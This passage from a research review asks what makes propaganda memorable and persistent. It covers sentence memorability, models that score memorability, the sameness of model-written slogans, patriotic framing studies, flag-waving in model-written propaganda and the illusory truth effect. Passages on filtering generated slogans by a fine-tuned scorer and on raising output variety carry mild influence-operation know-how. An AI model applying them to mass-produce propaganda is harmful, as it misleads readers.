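For propaganda, the choice of memory test depends on how the slogan will be used. People have to recall a slogan to chant it at a rally or repeat it to a neighbour, which favours short ones, but they only have to recognise a post when they see it again. A short slogan can therefore be easier to recall without being easier to recognise, and a study that measures only recognition may undervalue short slogans that people can pass on by word of mouth.

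Neither kind of test measures persistence if it is given too soon. The students' whole session took 10 to 15 minutes. The test was also easy, with an average score of 87 out of 100, which left little room to distinguish the best slogans from the merely good ones. Rankings could change later. If one slogan scored 90 after ten minutes and 20 after a month, while another scored 80 and then 40, the first would rank higher in the early test even though people remembered the second better a month later.

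People can remember exact wording for longer than this. Gurevich and Johnson (2010), in *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, exposed people once to 300-word texts without warning them of a memory test. Participants recognised and recalled full sentences more often than chance. In the last experiment, people described scenes six days after hearing a text and reproduced sentences from it without being asked to recall anything. A propagandist would hope for this sort of unprompted reuse. But the experiments tested whether people retain wording at all, and did not compare memorable phrasing with dull phrasing over the six days.

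### Distinctive meaning and people's poor judgment of it

Word choice may matter partly because unusual words tend to express unusual ideas. Clark, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of wording and meaning in *Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence memorability*. They took 2,500 six-word sentences from sources such as novels, news and film dialogue, and showed them one at a time to 500 native English speakers. According to the McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others*, each person saw about 1,000 sentences, some twice, and pressed a button when they noticed a repeat.

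The memorability score here is the share of correct responses, counting both the repeats that people caught and the new sentences they didn't mark as repeats. It is higher than a recognition score. If new and repeated sentences counted equally, someone who never pressed the button would score 0.5 on memorability and zero on recognition.

"Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98, and "The weather was warm and dry" scored 0.79. "We want to make it better", which could be a campaign promise, scored 0.56, near the bottom. It has no rare or concrete words, and many other sentences mean nearly the same thing.

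The researchers measured how distinctive a sentence's meaning is with Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if the sentences are unrelated. A sentence's distinctiveness is its average distance (one minus the cosine) from a large sample of other sentences.

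Distinctive sentences were easier to remember, even after the researchers accounted for how common and memorable the individual words were. The effect was largest when the words were forgettable, so ordinary words can make a memorable sentence if they express an unusual idea. The McGovern Institute describes meaning as the most important feature, but in the conference abstract, memorable words and distinctive meaning had effects of about the same size (0.33 and 0.31). Memorable words, such as "pineapple" and "avalanche", tend to have one meaning and few synonyms.

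People are bad at predicting these scores. Their judgments of how memorable a sentence is correlate with its measured memorability at only 0.24, and so account for about 6% of the variation. The film study, where people picked the right line about three-quarters of the time, tested something different, because the right line was the one other people had judged quotable. People may agree about what sounds memorable and still be wrong about what they will remember.

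### Scoring memorability automatically

*To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge the memorability of the same 2,500 sentences. The researchers first told models to act as experts in psycholinguistics and rate each sentence's memorability from 0 to 1. The ratings from GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were essentially unrelated to the measured scores, and adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Llama 3.1, because it sometimes replied with computer code instead of a number.

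They then fine-tuned the remaining models on 625 sentences with their measured scores and tested them on the rest. The fine-tuned models explained 45 to 49% of the variation in memorability. A simple statistical formula using distinctiveness, word memorability and word frequency explained 32%.

Those percentages look better after allowing for noise in the scores. When Clark, Tuckute and colleagues split their participants into two halves, the halves' scores for the same sentences correlated at only 0.56. The standard correction for using half the sample puts the reliability of the full scores at about 2 × 0.56 / (1 + 0.56), or 0.72. The remaining 28% of the variation is random error, which no scorer could predict. By this rough estimate, the fine-tuned models explained about two-thirds of the predictable variation.

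A model that cannot rate memorability when asked may also be unable to write memorable text when asked, although writing and rating are different tasks. An operator with a fine-tuned scorer could get around this by generating a thousand slogans and keeping the ones with the highest scores. Hackenburg and colleagues selected persuasive replies in a similar way, but nobody appears to have tried it with memorability. The scorer learned from everyday English sentences, so its accuracy on slogans is unknown. The models were small or old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones might give better ratings without fine-tuning.

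A simpler way to score slogans is to calculate their surprisal and distinctiveness directly. The example below uses two invented slogans for a public library, "Books open new worlds" and "Borrow a dragon tonight". The numbers are also invented and don't come from a real model.

To measure surprisal, the scorer gives a language model the context "a slogan for a public library" and records the probability it assigns to each word. Suppose the words of the first slogan have probabilities of 1/16, 1/32, 1/4 and 1/2. Their surprisals are 4, 5, 2 and 1 bits, an average of 3 bits per word. If the words of the second slogan have probabilities of 1/64, 1/4, 1/1,024 and 1/64, their surprisals are 6, 2, 10 and 6 bits, an average of 6 bits per word. Most of the difference comes from the word "dragon".

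The scorer measures distinctiveness by comparing each slogan's embedding with those of other slogans readers are likely to see, then subtracting the average similarity from 1. Suppose the others are conventional library slogans about reading and discovery. "Books open new worlds" has similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 to three of them, which average 0.75, so its distinctiveness is 0.25. "Borrow a dragon tonight" has an average similarity of 0.40, which gives it a distinctiveness of 0.60, so it scores better on both measures.

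Now suppose that the dragon slogan is a success and every library copies it, with "Take home a dragon", "Adopt a dragon this weekend" and so on. The same calculation could then give these results:

| Slogan | Surprisal per word | Distinctiveness among conventional slogans | Distinctiveness among dragon slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Books open new worlds" | 3 bits | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| "Borrow a dragon tonight" | 6 bits | 0.60 | 0.15 |

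The surprisal stays the same because the model and its context have not changed, but the ranking by distinctiveness reverses. High surprisal alone isn't enough to make wording memorable. The ungrammatical "Borrow a of tonight" would score even higher, but the film study suggests that unusual words work best in a normal sentence.

### The same item can be memorable or forgettable

Researchers disagree about whether memory behaves as in the last column of the table. Many treat memorability as a fixed property of an image or a word, like brightness, because different people tend to remember the same items. *Memorability as An Emergent Property* (Simpson, Wixted and Brady, 2026) argues that memorability depends on what else people have seen.

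Their argument starts from a standard model of recognition. When a person sees a test item, they sense how well it matches everything in memory. How strongly the match suggests that they saw the item before depends on how much likelier that match is for an item seen before than for a new one. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a face with a tattoo produces a strong match 80% of the time if the person saw it earlier and 1% of the time if not. A strong match is then 80 times likelier for a face seen before. If the percentages for an ordinary face are 80% and 20%, the ratio is only 4, because many new faces resemble ones the person has seen. The tattoo helps only because few of the other faces have one.

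In 10,000 simulated memory experiments with items made of random, meaningless features, some items were still consistently easier to recognise than others. These tended to be the ones least like the rest of the set (a correlation of −0.56 between similarity and memorability). Consistent differences between items therefore don't prove that memorability is built into them.

The next experiment tested people with real images. Each list of 40 included five images that ranged from very memorable to very forgettable in earlier research. The list also included eight images similar to the most memorable one, fewer similar to the next, and none similar to the least memorable. The old ranking reversed, with a correlation of −0.50 between the images' earlier and new scores.

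This took a strong manipulation, in which a fifth of the list resembled a single image. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the rankings of amusement park pictures were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.60) whether people saw them among other amusement parks or among mixed scenes. Simpson and colleagues reply that the odd pictures were odd in both settings. Thomas the Tank Engine, for example, looks like neither a roller coaster nor a pasture. They acknowledge they can't prove that no image is memorable in itself.

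These experiments used pictures, but the study of six-word sentences found a related effect. People were more likely to think they had already seen a new sentence if an earlier one was similar or even just shared an important word. A slogan's memorability score therefore depends partly on the other messages shown with it.

### How similar model-written text is

The surroundings matter more for AI-written slogans if models keep writing similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models wrote "Empower Your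 Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though both belong to the Qwen family.

High similarity scores have to be judged against a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of randomly paired responses, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is far too low, since two answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. They compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

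A smaller effect remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so if given the same request.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, supply the missing human comparison, and they do it for slogans. They had 95 people write 659 marketing slogans for a new smartphone and gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same task. They call the average similarity between two slogans from the same source its crowding, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare sources with a ratio:

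ρ = (1 − model crowding) / (1 − human crowding)

A ρ of 1 means the model's slogans are as varied as people's. If human crowding were 0.60 and the model's 0.70, ρ would be 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. All three models scored below 1 for slogans, both on overall meaning and on repeated wording and phrase patterns. This is the best evidence that models' slogans are more alike than people's, but it comes from one product and one basic prompt.

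An operator can reduce the default sameness of a model's writing, though perhaps not remove it. Azad and Baten brought models closer to human variety by raising the temperature or by telling the model to write as people with different personalities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery, or telling the model to avoid what other models would write, cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

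### If many posts share one model's style

Nobody has tested how this would affect memory for AI-written posts, so the effect can only be inferred. Suppose an operator uses one model with one prompt to write 500 slogans for the same cause, and a reader sees 30 of them. If the slogans resemble each other, she will find it hard to say which ones she has seen. She might correctly recognise 80% of those she saw but also "recognise" 40% of those she didn't, for a recognition score of 40 points. With 30 varied slogans, the same hit rate and 10% false alarms would give 70. (These figures are also invented.) Producing more slogans would then make each one less memorable.

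A low recognition score for wording might not matter to the operator. A reader who confuses 30 versions of a slogan may still remember what they all claimed, and the false alarms that lower her score show that even a version she hasn't seen feels familiar. A low score would matter more to a campaign that wants everyone to repeat one exact phrase.

Sameness could also affect comparisons between human and model-written text. In a feed full of similar AI-written posts, an odd slogan would stand out whether it came from a human or from a model with a better prompt. A typical AI slogan might stand out if most of the posts were written by humans. An experiment could find that people remember human slogans better, or worse, simply because of how many of each it showed them.

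The effect may not be large in practice. Real feeds mix politics with football and holiday photos, so few readers would see similar slogans as close together as the participants saw similar pictures. The slogan study also fits this account imperfectly. Its word features affected how often people recognised slogans they had seen, but had little effect on how often they wrongly recognised new ones, which should be the clearest sign of confusion between similar messages.

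### Evidence on AI-written slogans

There is no direct evidence on how well people remember AI-written slogans. Studies of AI advertising mostly measure which version people prefer, but in the 820 slogans, how much people liked a slogan was unrelated to how well they remembered it.

In the largest comparison, described in the University of Minnesota's *AI-generated ad slogans may rival those made by experts*, 6,000 consumers rated advertisements for ten well-known brands. The marketing researcher Joe Redden replaced the original taglines with ones from ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, people rated ChatGPT's taglines below the professionals' in nearly every product category, but the best one for each advertisement came close to the original and sometimes beat it. The ratings of these best taglines may partly reflect luck, as with the best GPT-3 articles. In *LLM-Generated Ads*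 (2025), people chose between advertisements aimed at particular personality types, and the AI-written ones received 51.1% of the clicks.

*Recontextualizing Famous Quotes for Brand Slogan Generation* (2026) comes closer to measuring memorability, because participants chose which of four slogans "hits you first". Slogans that a program adapted from famous quotations got 29.5% of 200 choices, and GPT-4o's got 19.5%. With so few choices, differences this large among the four methods would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The question also measures attention, which is only the first step towards being remembered.

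Eye movements give a more indirect hint about memorability. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* (Brown, 2025) reports an experiment in which 12 people read passages by three Danish authors and imitations by Microsoft's Copilot. Readers' eyes paused for less time on the AI text, a sign that it was easier to skim. If effort helps memory, as Hodges and colleagues argue, people should remember such text less well. But readers' pupils were wider for two of the three imitations, and wider pupils usually indicate more effort. The experiment also did not test memory for wording, and AI text is not always easier to read, as GPT-4.5's charity appeals showed.

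## Patriotic framing: its effect on people and its use by language models

Patriotic framing presents a claim or request as a matter of loyalty to, pride in or defence of one's country. For example, "Save water for Australia" adds a patriotic appeal to the plain request "Save water". The effect of the framing depends partly on the reader, since an appeal to Australia means little to someone in Norway. Researchers therefore can't measure that effect from the text alone, as they can length and surprisal.

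### Why an appeal to country might make a message last

The usual explanation draws on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. It holds that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. A reader who identifies with the nation may accept a claim tied to it more readily because the claim seems to come from her own side. She may defend the claim against correction because giving it up would feel disloyal. She may also repeat it to show that she belongs.

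If patriotic framing only made readers accept a claim more readily, it would increase only the immediate effect. For the claim's influence to last longer, readers would have to defend it, which would make their belief fade more slowly, or repeat it, which would keep it in circulation.

Patriotic framing could make a message more persuasive without making its effect fade more slowly. Suppose a plain message raises agreement by 4 points and a patriotic version raises it by 6, and a month later the effects are 2 and 3 points. The patriotic version still has the larger effect, but both have a retention of 50%, so their effects faded at the same rate.

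Results like these would count against the claim that patriotic framing slows forgetting or fading. The identity explanation would also be less plausible if the framing worked just as well on people who care little about their country, or if people repeated patriotic claims as readily in anonymous posts as under their own names, since an anonymous post can't show anyone that its writer belongs.

A national appeal may also push people in different directions. Discover Magazine's *The American flag further polarizes Democrats and Republicans* reports an experiment with 752 Americans. The researchers expected the flag to remind Democrats of Democratic values and Republicans of Republican ones, because each side thinks of its own values as American, and the results fit that expectation. Opposite effects can average out to near zero, so a study of patriotic framing has to look at different kinds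 of reader separately.

### One glimpse of a flag, eight months later

*A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism* (Carter, Ferguson and Hassin, 2011) makes the boldest claim for persistence. In its first experiment, run online around the 2008 presidential election, some participants saw a small American flag in the corner of a survey about how they intended to vote. Compared with people who saw no flag, they leaned more towards the Republican candidate, John McCain, and were more likely to report having voted for him. Eight months later, they were less satisfied with President Barack Obama's performance. A second experiment found an immediate shift towards conservative opinions but did not follow people over time.

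Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the second experiment as part of Many Labs, a project that retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples of people (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). Participants looked at four photographs and guessed what time of day each was taken. For half of the participants, two of the photographs included an American flag. Everyone then answered eight questions on issues such as abortion and gun control.

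The original experiment found a difference of 0.50 standard deviations between the groups, but it had so few participants that the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. Among 4,896 participants in the United States, Klein and colleagues found a difference of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. None of the 25 American samples showed a significant shift in the expected direction. The researchers also asked participants how strongly they identified with being American. If the flag worked through national identity, it should have had more effect on those who identified strongly, but strength of identification made no significant difference to the flag's effect.

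The original researchers questioned what the new data could show about their theory in *Commentary on the attempt to replicate the effect of the American flag* (2014). They later pooled all their experiments, two published and 31 unpublished, in *Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined* (Carter, Pandey and colleagues, 2020). Across 9,656 participants, the average effect was 0.038 standard deviations and not significant.

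The earlier experiments found larger effects than the later ones. The trend line starts at about 0.20 in mid-2006 and drops by 0.027 a year, reaching zero around the end of 2013. Carter and colleagues prefer the explanation that the flag's meaning changed. After the attacks of September 2001 and years of Republican government, Americans may have associated the flag with Republicans, and this association may have weakened under Obama. But the early experiments were also much smaller, and small experiments produce more flukes. Carter and colleagues accept that false positives are also a plausible explanation.

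Many Labs did not repeat the eight-month follow-up, but that result depends on an immediate effect that has mostly disappeared. Carter and colleagues say they never thought the flag itself stayed in people's minds for eight months. They suggest that it nudged some people towards saying they would vote for McCain, that saying so made them more likely to do it, and that having voted against Obama made them harder to please once he was president. On this account, the effect lasted because it changed how people voted, and anything else that tipped the vote would have had an effect that lasted as long.

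A flag in the corner of a page is also a weaker test of patriotic framing than a patriotic message, because it contains no claim or request. The failed flag experiments show that a national symbol does little on its own, but they do not show whether people respond to an argument that a particular policy is patriotic.

### Calling environmental protection patriotic

One line of environmental research tests such an argument, starting from system justification, the tendency to see one's country's social and economic arrangements as fair and worth protecting. People with a strong tendency to do this often resist environmental policies, perhaps because the policies imply that those arrangements are flawed. In 2010, Irina Feygina and colleagues tried presenting environmental protection as a way to preserve the American way of life.

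Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, describe that experiment and their attempt to repeat it. All 41 original participants, students at New York University, read a passage about how much their well-being depended on the country they lived in, followed by a neutral statement about environmental research. One group then read two more sentences, the second of which was "It is patriotic to conserve the country's natural resources." Among students who did not read these two sentences, those who scored higher on system justification tended to be less willing to act for the environment. This link disappeared among students who did read them.

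The finding influenced later work on how to talk to conservatives about the climate, but the evidence was weak. The study had 41 participants, about 20 in each group, and the direct comparison among students high in system justification was not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.09).

Kim and colleagues recruited 567 American adults online. They kept the two original groups and added a third that read nothing, in case the passage about depending on one's country was itself affecting people. Participants reported how likely they were to act for the environment and chose which of seven petitions to sign. The middle two columns of the following table are estimates for people one standard deviation below and above average on system justification.

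| What participants read | Would sign most petitions: low system justification | Would sign most petitions: high system justification | Average number of petitions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 40% | 3.31 |
| Country passage only | 61% | 35% | 3.28 |
| Country passage and patriotic sentences | 48% | 50% | 3.17 |

The patriotic sentences seem to have attracted some people who liked the status quo and put off a similar number who didn't, leaving the average almost unchanged. The evidence for this pattern is weak. When the researchers analysed the exact number of petitions instead of grouping people into "none", "a few" and "most", the patriotic sentences made a reliable difference only for people with extremely high system justification, above about 7.5 on a nine-point scale where the average was 3.8. The original finding on intentions to act did not replicate. People low in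 system justification reported weaker intentions after reading the patriotic message than after reading nothing.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar message in a larger study. It randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 climate messages or tasks, or to a control group that read a literary passage. The message told people how much they depended on their country, described how climate change threatened its way of life, and invited them to protect it. According to Kim and colleagues, this raised belief in climate change by 0.85 percentage points, support for climate policies by 0.74 points and willingness to share climate information on social media by 5.81 points. It had no effect on how much work people did in a dull number-checking task that paid for trees to be planted.

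The gains are small even for this kind of study. The best of the 11 approaches for each outcome raised belief by 2.3 points, policy support by 2.6 and sharing by 12.1, and the patriotic message was not the best for any of them. Average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room to raise it.

The increase in sharing can't be credited to patriotism, because nearly all of the 11 approaches made people more willing to share. The experiment also did not test the identity explanation's prediction that people will repeat patriotic claims. Participants only said whether they would share a fact about eating less meat and dairy, which was the same for everyone and had no patriotic wording.

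Studies disagree about who responds to the patriotic framing. Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024) studied it in the United States and elsewhere, and the BPS Research Digest presents their results as a possible way to persuade both liberals and conservatives to support environmental policies. Another analysis of the data from 63 countries, which Kim and colleagues summarise, found that the message increased belief in both political groups but increased policy support only among liberals. Conservatives, whom the framing was originally meant to win over, did less of the tree-planting task after reading it.

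All these experiments measured people's responses in the same session as the message. They show that calling a policy patriotic can have a small immediate effect on some people, and that this effect may be negative. They provide no evidence about whether it lasts longer than the effect of a plain message.

### Nationalist propaganda in Germany and China

Some research on real nationalist propaganda covers longer periods. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans of different ages. People who had grown up under the Nazi regime were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. They were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme views across many questions. Because the surveys took place more than fifty years after the regime fell, this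 is one of the clearest cases of propaganda having a lasting effect on beliefs.

It is much less clear that the nationalist framing was responsible. These people had spent years in schools that taught racial hatred and in the Hitler Youth, which became compulsory, while the state controlled radio, newspapers and film and punished dissent. They heard the same ideas repeatedly at an impressionable age and seldom heard a rebuttal. The study also had no comparison group that received equally intense propaganda without the appeal to the nation. It shows that indoctrination can last a lifetime, but it can't separate the effect of the framing from those of schooling, repetition and coercion.

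The effect was also largest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. The propaganda seems to have worked best where it matched what families and neighbours already thought. They could have kept reinforcing the belief after 1945, so its survival does not mean that the original messages were enough to sustain it.

Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao avoided most of these problems by using random assignment. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), they showed more than 6,800 people in China nationalist videos taken from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and news broadcasts. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility lasted for up to a week. The videos did not improve viewers' opinion of the government's performance or change their stated willingness to protest.

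These results differ from those of Huang's experiment, in which heavy-handed official messages worsened opinions of the government but made people less willing to protest. Both kinds of propaganda were patriotic, so messages that appeal to the same loyalty, such as an entertaining drama about a foreign enemy and a stiff official statement, may have quite different effects.

Mattingly and Yao's study assigned people to groups at random, so coercion and schooling can't explain the difference between the groups. They may still explain why the videos worked, since the viewers had already seen similar messages in school and on television, and a short clip could have revived an old belief instead of creating a new one. A drama also has actors, music and a plot, so its effect is weak evidence for what a single patriotic sentence would do. The week-long effect is the best evidence here that the influence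 of nationalist content can last beyond the session in which people see it. To show that nationalism made the effect last, an experiment would need to compare the video with an equally moving one without the nationalism.

### Flag-waving in model-written articles

Researchers can more easily study whether language models use patriotic appeals, because they can count the appeals without following readers for months. Jose and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3. They started with 1,000 news articles, 553 of which they had classed as propaganda, and had a smaller OpenAI model reduce each article to a thesis statement of a sentence or two. One thesis was that disagreements over customs rules made the Brexit negotiations uncertain and raised concerns about peace in Ireland. The three models then wrote propaganda and neutral articles from such statements.

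To count techniques, the researchers trained a separate classifier to detect each one in individual sentences, using news articles that people had annotated. Jose and colleagues dropped "casting doubt on someone's credibility", one of their six techniques, because that classifier's labels often differed from those of human readers. The table compares the models' propaganda with human propaganda on the other five.

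| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | about 3 times as much | more | more |
| Loaded (strongly emotional) language | more | more | more |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | more | more | more |
| Appeal to fear | about 4 times as much | no clear difference | about twice as much |
| Name-calling | no clear difference | about a third as much | about half as much |

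The differences in flag-waving were large and statistically significant for all three models. The test pairs each of a model's articles with each human-written one and counts how often the model's contains more flag-waving. Judging from the published figures, the researchers seem to have compared about 100 articles from each source, not all 1,000. If so, GPT-4o's article contained more flag-waving in about 89% of pairs and Mistral's in about 80%, counting ties as half.

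Llama and Mistral also used more flag-waving than people did in articles that were supposed to be neutral, while GPT-4o did not differ significantly from people. However, a second classifier, which judges whole articles, labelled 14% of Llama's neutral articles and about a quarter of Mistral's as propaganda, compared with none of GPT-4o's. The extra flag-waving may therefore reflect a general failure to write neutrally rather than a specifically patriotic habit.

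### Could longer articles or the instructions explain the result?

Jose and colleagues compared the number of flagged sentences per article and describe no adjustment for length, although a longer article has more chances to include any technique. If a person uses flag-waving in two of 20 sentences and a model uses it in six of 60, the model's count is three times as high even though both use it in 10% of their sentences.

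Length alone can't explain the whole pattern. If the models had only written longer articles in a human style, their counts would have risen for every technique, but Llama and Mistral used less name-calling than people, and GPT-4o used about the same amount. The models must have favoured some techniques over others. Length could still have exaggerated the threefold difference for GPT-4o if its articles were longer, or hidden part of it if they were shorter. Counting flagged sentences per 100 sentences would correct for this.

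A bigger concern is that the researchers told the models to take an extreme position and write with urgency, whereas the human articles came from existing news collections, whose writers had no such instructions and may have been more restrained. The comparison therefore shows how three models respond to a request for extreme propaganda, not how much flag-waving they add unprompted. The researchers also used a very low temperature (0.1), so any patriotic phrase a model tends to produce would recur across many of its articles.

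The result also depends on which human texts a model is compared with. According to History News Network's *Democrats played up the flag at their convention. Was that risky?*, 43% of Mitt Romney's advertisements and 34% of Barack Obama's in the 2012 presidential campaign showed an American flag. These figures cover images rather than words, but they suggest that campaigns use patriotic appeals heavily. A model could therefore use more patriotic appeals than a partisan news site but fewer than an ordinary campaign advertisement.

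### What the flag-waving classifier counts

Flag-waving is a broader category than patriotism. Jose and colleagues define it as "playing on strong national feeling", or on feeling for another group such as a race, gender or political side, to promote an action or idea. Their example from human propaganda praises someone for having "fought for and delivered for the Hispanic community", which appeals to an ethnic group. Their example from a model calls an issue "a matter of survival for our democracy", which could be patriotic or about a system of government. They don't report how many of the sentences labelled as flag-waving appealed to a nation, so models might use more flag-waving than people without using more patriotic framing.

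The flag-waving classifier scored best of the six classifiers on test sentences from the annotated news articles. Of the sentences it flagged, 92% contained the technique, and it found 91% of all the sentences that did.

The classifier did less well on text written by a model. Three trained readers marked techniques in 200 of Llama's articles, and the researchers compared the readers' counts with each other and with the classifier's. They used kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The readers did not fully agree with one another about flag-waving (0.62 to 0.72), and the classifier agreed with them less (0.40 to 0.49).

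Some of the errors occur because the classifier reacts to phrases such as "our state" and "our community" whatever the context, which is why it flagged the sentence about praying after an earthquake. A model that often writes "our" will therefore score higher even when its text doesn't appeal to loyalty. This could explain part of the excess in Llama's and Mistral's neutral articles, which should contain few real appeals.

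The human readers marked only Llama's articles, so the check on human agreement also left out GPT-4o, which had the highest flag-waving count. The check treated all counts of four or more as the same, so it could not show whether the classifier is accurate for articles with a lot of flag-waving. The differences are large enough that the direction of the result is probably right, but "three times as much" is a rough figure.

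None of this measures patriotic slogans. The models wrote full articles, and the six techniques did not include slogans, which some other classifications treat as a separate technique. The researchers left out repetition because a classifier that processes one sentence at a time can't detect a phrase that recurs across a text. A patriotic refrain that appears five times would therefore count only as five flagged sentences, although it may be much easier to remember than a patriotic sentence that appears once.

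Labelling short texts is also harder. Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, asked three people to choose the main propaganda technique in each of 355 tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine. All three chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets. They had to pick one label even when a tweet used several techniques, so part of the disagreement was about which one mattered most. "Defend our homeland" would be hard to label for the same reason, because it appeals to patriotism, hints at a threat and is a slogan. A yes-or-no question about each slogan would be a better way to count patriotic ones.

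### Newer models and the effect on readers

The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may not use the same techniques as often. Jose and colleagues' retraining experiment shows how easily a model's use of them can change. Before retraining, Llama's propaganda contained an average of 24.1 instances of the five techniques per article. The most effective method cut this to 1.8, and it reduced flag-waving more than the other two methods did. Developers adjust their models in similar ways for many other reasons, so a newer model might use more flag-waving than GPT-4o or hardly any. The study also left out the models that refused to write propaganda, which may differ from the others in how they use these techniques.

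Jose and colleagues suggest that emotional language and appeals to national pride may explain why model-written propaganda can be persuasive, and they cite the GPT-3 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues. That experiment gives the idea little support, because GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the human originals. Jose and colleagues showed their own articles only to the three readers who labelled them.

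Adding more patriotic language may not make model-written text more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 conversations, models told to appeal to listeners' existing values, the strategy closest to patriotic framing, were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Patriotic sentences put off some readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, as heavy-handed messages did in Huang's research in China. One patriotic sentence may help an article with a sympathetic audience, but a dozen may make it read like propaganda. Counting the sentences can't show how many are too many, or whether readers would remember any of them a week later.

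## Repetition and copying: how a message stays in circulation

Most of the experiments described so far showed people a message once, so they could not measure the effects of repetition or copying. Repetition can make a claim easier to believe. Copying keeps a claim in circulation but may change its wording.

### Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure trivia statements, then later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and new statements.

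The most common explanation is that a familiar statement takes less effort to process, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. This habit works well when most of what they hear is accurate, but it also helps anyone who repeats a lie. The explanation may conflict with the advice on memorable slogans, since Hodges and colleagues found that people remembered harder wording better. A slogan full of rare words might stay in memory but seem less true than a plain one.

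Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raised perceived truth by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.41 for ordinary statements but 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily. It was 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, the category closest to slogans, but this figure is based on only 12 estimates.

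The effect was also larger when people simply read or heard a statement the first time (0.47) than when they had to judge whether it was true (0.10). This probably favours slogans, because few people stop to check whether a poster is true.

Most of this research uses trivia that people have no strong views about. Political claims might be different, although one article is titled *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. A bigger problem is that many slogans make no claim. "Keep Calm and Carry On" is an instruction, so nobody can rate it as true or false. The illusory truth effect can apply only to something it implies, such as the idea that staying calm will help win the war.

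### What each extra repetition adds

If repetition helps, campaigners need to know how much is enough. Hassan and Barber (2021) tested this in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, using trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". In their second experiment, 57 people spent more than an hour looking at statements that appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated the truth of these and some new statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

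| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating | Gain per extra exposure since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 0.07 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.01 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 0.02 |

The first exposure added about as much as the next 26 combined. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were small enough to be due to chance.

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel tested repetition in conditions closer to ordinary life, where few people see propaganda 27 times in an hour. They sent 435 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days, each containing a trivia statement and asking how interesting it was. On day 16, participants rated the truth of ten statements, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey.

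Belief rose by about the same amount each time the number of views doubled. Averaged over true and false statements, the results fit this formula:

truth rating = 3.84 + 0.25 × log₂(number of views)

Each doubling of the number of views adds 0.25 points on the six-point scale. (The paper describes 0.25 as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, but the way it codes the numbers makes each step a doubling.) Going from one view to 16 therefore adds one point, while a seventeenth view would add only about 0.02. On average, a false statement that people had seen 16 times seemed about as true as a true statement they were seeing for the first time.

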